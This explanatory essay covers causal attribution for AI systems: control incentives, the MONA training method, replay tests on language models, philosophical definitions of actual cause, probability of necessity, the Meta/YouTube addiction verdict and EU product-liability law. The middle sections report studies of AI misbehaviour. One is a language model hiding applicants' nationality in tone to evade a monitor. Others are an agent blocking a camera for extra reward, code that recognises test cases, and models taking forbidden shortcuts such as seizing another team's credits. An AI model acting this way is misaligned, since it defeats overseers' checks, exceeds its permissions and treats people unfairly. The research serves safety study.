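### "Everything else being equal"

The test requires working out what would happen if one variable stayed as it was and nothing else changed. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that this can be impossible. They describe a mobile game in which an AI system chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to somebody with an expensive mace may conclude that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buy a mace. To remove the incentive to choose opponents for this effect, the designers have the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

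But a player who fights someone with a mace also learns how to use a mace. The records then contain only two kinds of player:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Unchanged | Sword | Sword |
| Mace | Favours the mace | Mace | Mace |

The system must predict what a player with the original ranking and mace skills would buy, but there are no such players. If it attributes the second purchase to the ranking, it will predict that this player buys the cheaper sword, and the method works. If it attributes the purchase to skill, it will predict a mace and keep choosing opponents with maces. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, as two did for the bank's risk scores. A few unusual players could show which is right, but they may not be representative of the rest. For example, an artist might keep the original ranking and buy the mace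 for its looks.

Everitt's group replied that a system may still influence a variable for which it has no control incentive, and added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, since the system may learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the ranking. He seems to be right about systems that learn from records like these. The theorem about incentives assumes that the system optimises the modified objective correctly, but the records don't determine what that objective is. The replay test has the same weakness if the auditor builds her simulator from the same records. To separate skill from ranking, somebody would have to vary them independently, for instance by teaching randomly chosen players to use a mace without making them lose to one.

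The method can work well when the variables can be separated. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman imagines a site that plans a sequence of five posts. Users click on a cat post half the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who has clicked on one panda post will click on all the others. If users leave the first time they don't click, five panda posts earn 2.0 clicks on average and five cat posts earn 0.97. If users' opinions stayed fixed, the panda posts would earn only 0.66, so a system that ignores changes of opinion would show the cat posts. Holtman adds that it would be hard to model each user's original opinions from clicks alone, and that no objective can help if every available post changes people's minds.

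The need for a simulator is harder to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify their objective beyond a single step, because the rest of the environment becomes a recanting witness. For example, which users are active affects both clicks directly and how tastes develop later. In a simulator, the designer can calculate both effects, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. Someone also has to draw the causal graph and make the partly moral decision about which variables are delicate.

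### Removing the reward for later steps

A more recent method doesn't require anyone to name the side channel. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In the cases they study, an early action sets up a reward that arrives later. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

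reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

MONA trains each step without counting later rewards. The MONA paper proves that a system trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on the sum of all rewards, so it gives the system a control incentive on all of those later states and rewards. Under MONA, the system therefore has no incentive to use a side channel that would benefit it only at a later step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

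In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model avoided the monitor's penalties but scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

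The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, so the correct answer stayed the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to pass this information on through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA. Both models had received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from whether the reward for the final decision also shaped the rewriting.

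In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on through tone. Training with the monitor may therefore not be what led the model to hide nationality. The researchers think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. An auditor who finds a hidden channel should therefore test what made the system use it.

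MONA fails if approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't stop single-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

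*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the effect of an imperfect overseer. Camera Dropbox is a grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and be rewarded for two. In the original results, which Heath rechecked from the published data, agents used this trick in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera either, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided the trick only because it had not yet learned to do much.

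### Replay tests on language models

Language models adapt to their instructions, so an auditor can often change a payoff without retraining them. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and was asking about aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. It had apparently given the first answer partly to get help to the user.

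Another of their tests shows how a change in behaviour can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also drew attention to the text's subject, which could explain the refusal. The auditor has to change the payoff without giving the model other new information, which is hard to do in words.

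In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) changed the working environment instead. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service within its budget and could take credits from another team. Each model did each version of each task three times.

| Version of the task | Share of runs with the shortcut |
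|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are close to a frozen-channel test. The rules are the same in both, but in the last row the shortcut no longer helps complete the task, and the models almost stopped using it. This is good evidence that they used the shortcut because it helped complete the task, at least when they had permission. The first two rows suggest that payoffs also matter when the shortcut is forbidden. By contrast, telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

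Shortcut use varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs with a shortcut, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. With so few cases, the experiment provides little evidence about what shapes the behaviour of most of the other models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also stress that they observed behaviour, not goals, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. In 11 of the 1,680 runs, the model's output clearly mentioned that it might be in a test. Models may have detected this possibility in other runs without mentioning it, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a possible test would also pass a replay test.

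## Attributing one particular outcome

Families, insurers and courts usually ask about one person. Suppose the sepsis alert fires for a patient, a doctor starts antibiotics immediately, and the patient survives. The alert prevents 148 deaths among 10,000 patients in the invented hospital, but that figure doesn't show whether this patient would otherwise have died. An event that caused the outcome in a particular case is called an actual cause, and the term is hard to define.

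### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, which courts use, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. Lewis asks what would have happened if an event had been absent but everything before it had stayed the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. So when we imagine the ward without the alert, the patient is just as ill. We don't infer from the missing alert that the patient was healthy.

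Now suppose a nurse was already on her way to the bed. She would have noticed the sepsis at 14:02, and antibiotics two minutes later would have worked just as well. The alert now fails the but-for test, although it led to the treatment that saved the patient. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the alert prompted treatment before the nurse could.

Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. By 14:03 the nurse has seen the drip and moved on. The drug is in the patient's blood only because of the alert, and if the drug vanished at that moment, the patient would die. This chain leads from the alert to the patient's survival, so Lewis counts the alert as a cause.

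Such chains also connect events that most people would not call cause and effect. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the boulder caused him to survive.

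### Holding the other facts as they were

Hitchcock looks instead for an active route. A route from an event to an outcome is active if the outcome depends on the event when we hold the variables off that route at their actual values. In the case of the alert, the nurse did not treat the patient. If the alert had not fired and she had still not treated the patient, the patient would have died, so the route through the doctor is active.

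The computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a more general definition, at first with Judea Pearl. Its third version appears in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and applies to a structural causal model. For this patient, the model could be:

- *A* = 1 if the alert fires
- *D* = *A*: the doctor starts antibiotics at 14:00 if the alert fires
- *N* = 1 if *D* = 0: the nurse starts them at 14:02 if the doctor has not
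- *S* = 1 if *D* = 1 or *N* = 1: the patient survives if either of them does so

In the actual case, *A* = 1, *D* = 1, *N* = 0 and *S* = 1. An event or set of events is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the alert meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The event and the outcome both happened | Yes: *A* = 1 and *S* = 1 |
| AC2 | With some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the outcome | Yes: hold *N* at 0 and set *A* to 0. Then *D* = 0, so *S* = 0 |
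| AC3 | No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions | Yes: the alert is a single event |

The set of variables held fixed may be empty, so anything that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause.

The definition does not count the fact that the nurse was on her way as a cause of the patient's survival. Let *B* be 1 if she was coming, and let *N* be 1 only if *B* = 1 and *D* = 0. Setting *B* to 0 makes no difference to the patient, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, because the doctor has already started the antibiotics. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that the alert saved the patient and that the nurse would have done so without it.

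### One patient and the average

To calculate a path-specific effect for the designed pathway, we usually hold the off-path variables at their values in the reference condition. Here that is the condition without the alert, in which the nurse would have treated the patient. If we hold her action fixed at treatment, the patient survives whether or not the doctor acts, so the designed pathway has no effect on this patient. To test for an actual cause, we instead hold her action at what she did with the alert running, which was nothing. The patient then survives only if the doctor acts, so the designed pathway does have an effect. For one patient, this is what Weinberger calls a necessary effect.

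The number of patients a system has saved in this sense can therefore exceed the number of deaths it has prevented. Suppose a vendor correctly reports 500 rescues in which the alert was an actual cause of survival, but nurses would have rescued 400 of those patients a few minutes later without it. The alert then prevented only 100 deaths, and a hospital deciding whether to renew its contract needs that number.

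Hitchcock's test can also show which pathway saved a patient. Suppose the nurse was on her way only because the system had made staff more vigilant. Without the system, there would have been no alert and no nurse on her way, so the system is a but-for cause of survival. We test the designed pathway by holding the nurse at not treating the patient and switching off the alert. The patient dies, so this pathway was active. We test the side channel by holding the doctor's treatment in place and removing the nurse's added vigilance. The patient survives, so the side channel was not active. The designed pathway therefore saved the patient, although the side channel would have done so if the doctor had not.

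### Two sufficient causes

The answer is less clear when both routes operate. Suppose the system leads to both early antibiotics and close monitoring, and either would have been enough to save the patient. If we hold one in place and remove the other, the patient still survives, so neither route is active. But without the system, the patient would have died. Halpern uses an example with this structure to object to Hitchcock's definition. Halpern's own definition correctly counts the system as a cause, but it doesn't assign the rescue to one pathway. The case report should state that either route would have been sufficient.

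The actions of separate parties can also overlap in this way. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Verdict under Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only company A is a cause |
| 50 kg | The two together are a cause, and each is part of it |

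The last verdict may seem too lenient on each company, and each counted as a cause under earlier versions of the definition. The difference is partly one of wording, since "part of a cause" serves much the same purpose. The verdict in the middle row is harder to accept. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor too, and suggests measuring degrees of blame separately, taking into account what each company knew about the other's dumping.

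### A threat that the system made and cancelled

Suppose hospital software suggests penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, and the software's allergy check then cancels the suggestion. The patient survives, and would also have survived without the software. But if we hold the dangerous suggestion in place and remove the software, nothing cancels it and the patient dies. So by Halpern's definition, the software is a cause of the patient's survival, which seems absurd.

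Halpern accepts that no version of the definition handles such cases by itself. The remedy is to ignore hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Software making a suggestion when it isn't there is about as abnormal as a situation can be, so we cannot use that situation to show that the software saved anyone.

If the software never made a dangerous suggestion, the 2015 definition gives the right answer on its own. Removing the allergy check would have changed nothing, so the check is not by itself a cause of survival. It is only part of a cause, along with the fact that the prescription was safe. A vendor therefore cannot count every safe prescription that its software screened as a life saved.

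### Who chooses the model, and what is normal?

The verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. In a model without *D* and *N*, the patient simply survives if the alert fires or the nurse is coming. These two conditions are symmetrical, and neither is a cause by itself. The alert is singled out as a cause only when the model includes who actually treated the patient. Adding a variable has a worse result in the penicillin case, where the software counts as a cause of survival only if the model includes the dangerous suggestion.

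This objection is serious in a dispute, because each side can choose the model that favours it. Halpern replies that a richer model reflects an interest in how the outcome came about, so a different verdict may be the right answer to a different question. Halpern also doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation correct, as opposed to useful. Gallow, in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, offers a theory in which a causal claim always survives the addition of variables. Others accept that causal claims depend on the model. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes views on which one event causes another only relative to a suitable model, or relative to what counts as the normal state of affairs.

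An auditor can reduce disputes by agreeing on the variables before an incident. The pathway statement already lists the warning, the order and the first dose. For individual cases, the hospital should also record whether anyone else had noticed the patient's condition and what they were about to do.

Normality raises a similar problem. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that structural equations are not enough to determine causes, and adds a theory of defaults. But people can disagree about what is normal. If the alert fails to fire and a patient dies, the vendor may say that wards normally have no alert, so the infection caused the death. The family may say that a hospital with an alert normally gets a warning, so the alert's failure caused it. The best reply is that any comparison requires a similar choice. An auditor estimating an average effect has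 to choose a reference condition, and she can state what counts as normal in the same document.

These examples also assume that treatment determines whether a patient lives, whereas real treatment only changes the odds. In the invented hospital, early antibiotics with ordinary staff raise the chance of survival from 86% to 90%. Lewis extended his theory to such cases by requiring that the outcome would have been *much* less likely without the event. A fall from 90% to 86% hardly qualifies, so on this test the antibiotics would cause almost no individual patient's survival, even though they save 4 patients in every 100.

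### The probability that the system was necessary

It may be possible to calculate how likely the system is to have made the difference for one person, even when nobody can determine what would have happened to that person without it. The probability of necessity is the probability that someone who was harmed when the system was used would not have been harmed without it.

Suppose 6% of people suffer a harm with a system and 4% without it, and confounding plays no part in the difference. Among 10,000 people, 600 suffer the harm with the system and 400 would suffer it without. At most 400 of the 600 would have suffered it anyway, so at least 200 owe it to the system. The probability of necessity is therefore at least one third. In general, if *p*₁ is the risk with the system and *p*₀ the lower risk without it,

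probability of necessity ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

It equals one third if the system never prevents the harm. If the system also protects some people, it must harm more than 200 to produce the same totals.

| People the system protects | People who suffer the harm either way | People who suffer it only with the system | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 | 1/2 |
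| 400 | 0 | 600 | 1 |

The two risks are the same in every row, so a trial of any size could leave the probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

Civil courts often ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If an AI system never prevents the harm in question, the probability that it caused a particular person's harm exceeds one half only when it more than doubles the risk, for instance from 4% to over 8%. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the system probably made no difference to that person, unless there is reason to think that it never prevents the harm.

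Information about the person can change the answer. Suppose half of all users are heavy users, whose risk is 9% with the system and 4% without it. The other half have a risk of 3% with the system and 4% without it. The overall risks are still 6% and 4%. But for a heavy user who suffers the harm, the probability of necessity is at least 5/9, or 56%, which might be enough to win a case that would fail on the overall figures.

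The same calculation works for a pathway if an experiment can switch it off. If the risk is 6% with the full system and 5% with one feature removed, at least one in six of the people who suffer the harm would have avoided it without that feature. The calculation also works for benefits. In the invented hospital, 9,008 of 10,000 patients survive with the alert and 8,860 without it. The probability that a given survivor lived because of the alert is therefore at least 148/9,008, or 1.6%. It is at most 12.7%, because only 1,140 patients would have died without the alert.

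The probability of necessity applies the but-for test, so it misses pre-emption. The system may have caused the harm to some of the 400 people who would have suffered it anyway, by acting before another cause could. The figure of one third may therefore understate how often the system was an actual cause. The two risks aren't enough to calculate by how much, because they contain no information about how each harm came about.

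### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by YouTube was a "substantial factor" in causing one user's harm. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom court documents call KGM, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jury set damages at $3 million and added $3 million as punishment.

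The companies argued that her problems mainly had other causes, pointing to divorce and verbal abuse in her family, trouble at school and social struggles (Yuan, 2026, *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*). But a substantial factor need not be the sole cause, as an attorney's analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026) emphasises. Even under a but-for test, family troubles would defeat the claim only if they would have caused the same harm without the apps.

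The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. This doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of the harm, since there is no unique way to divide harm among overlapping contributions. YouTube's position was somewhat like the smaller polluter's. According to its data, KGM had watched its short videos, the part of the site with an endless feed, for an average of about a minute a day. If Instagram alone would have caused the same harm, YouTube might not count as a cause at all under Halpern's definition, but the jury could still hold it partly responsible.

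Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both companies appealed the verdict in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### Separating design from content

Much of the legal dispute is about which causal pathway counts, the one through Instagram's content or the one through its design. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court told the jurors to disregard the posts and videos that KGM saw. Meta objected that the evidence at trial repeatedly tied her problems to this content rather than to autoplay or infinite scroll, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Kuhl found substantial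 evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

Design and content probably work together. Infinite scroll can keep a child on an app for hours only if the app has something she wants to see. If the harm needed both, each was a but-for cause, and evidence that the content mattered doesn't rule out the design as a cause. A finding that design was a substantial factor doesn't require the much stronger claim that the design would have harmed her with any content. The relevant comparison is between the app as it was and an app with the same posts but without the disputed features.

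For autoplay and infinite scroll, researchers could make that comparison by giving randomly chosen users the same posts in a feed that stops. A court could use the average result to calculate a minimum probability of necessity. Adding an optional safety tool would be a poor substitute for removing a feature. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* cites internal company data showing that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits, so offering these tools would have changed little for most children.

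Recommendation systems are much harder to separate from content. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists them among the features the plaintiffs blamed. But a recommender affects users mainly by choosing what they see:

recommender → posts shown → harm

Holding the posts fixed blocks most of this pathway. The feed experiments face the same difficulty, since changing the ranking changes the posts. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a recommendation is an opinion, and therefore speech that the US Constitution protects even when an algorithm expresses it. He also argues that removing Section 230's protection would mainly burden small sites with expensive lawsuits that eventually fail.

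That argument is about which causes the law may punish, and it could be right even if recommendations do cause harm. It is weaker against autoplay, which starts the next video whatever the video is. An appeals court could therefore treat the features differently. The verdict would then be hard to interpret, because a single finding that "design" was a substantial factor doesn't show how much the jury relied on each feature.

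### Presumptions about cause in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for claimants to prove causation. It revises the rules on liability for defective products and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It too distinguishes design from content, since it does not treat information as a product. It covers medically certified damage to psychological health as well as physical injury.

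Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10, a court must presume the causal link in two situations:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that the link is likely.

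The directive gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Courts must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but excessively difficult to prove, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

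Suppose the sepsis software fails to flag a patient, who then dies after late treatment. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective, so the wording of its intended purpose may matter again. If the court finds a defect, it would probably have to presume that the defect caused the death, because death is a typical result of untreated sepsis. The vendor might rebut this with records showing that the patient was already on antibiotics when the warning should have come. Its liability to the family would not be reduced merely because a nurse also missed the signs.

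The question is whether the defect caused the damage, which is narrower than whether the system caused the harm. The comparison is with the same software without the defect, not with a ward without software. If false alarms distract nurses from another patient, for example, the family has to show that the number of false alarms was a defect.

The directive does not define "likely" as a number, so courts will have to decide whether a one-third probability of necessity is enough. The directive states that the usual standard of proof, often a high degree of probability, would undermine the right to compensation in complex cases. Even when a court presumes a causal link, an auditor should not report it as an established fact, because the presumption only settles who loses when the evidence is incomplete.

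The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so both regimes will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must write the new directive into national law by the same date, but some are late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

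The directive also leaves gaps. For example, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under it. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, already includes a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by an AI system, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.
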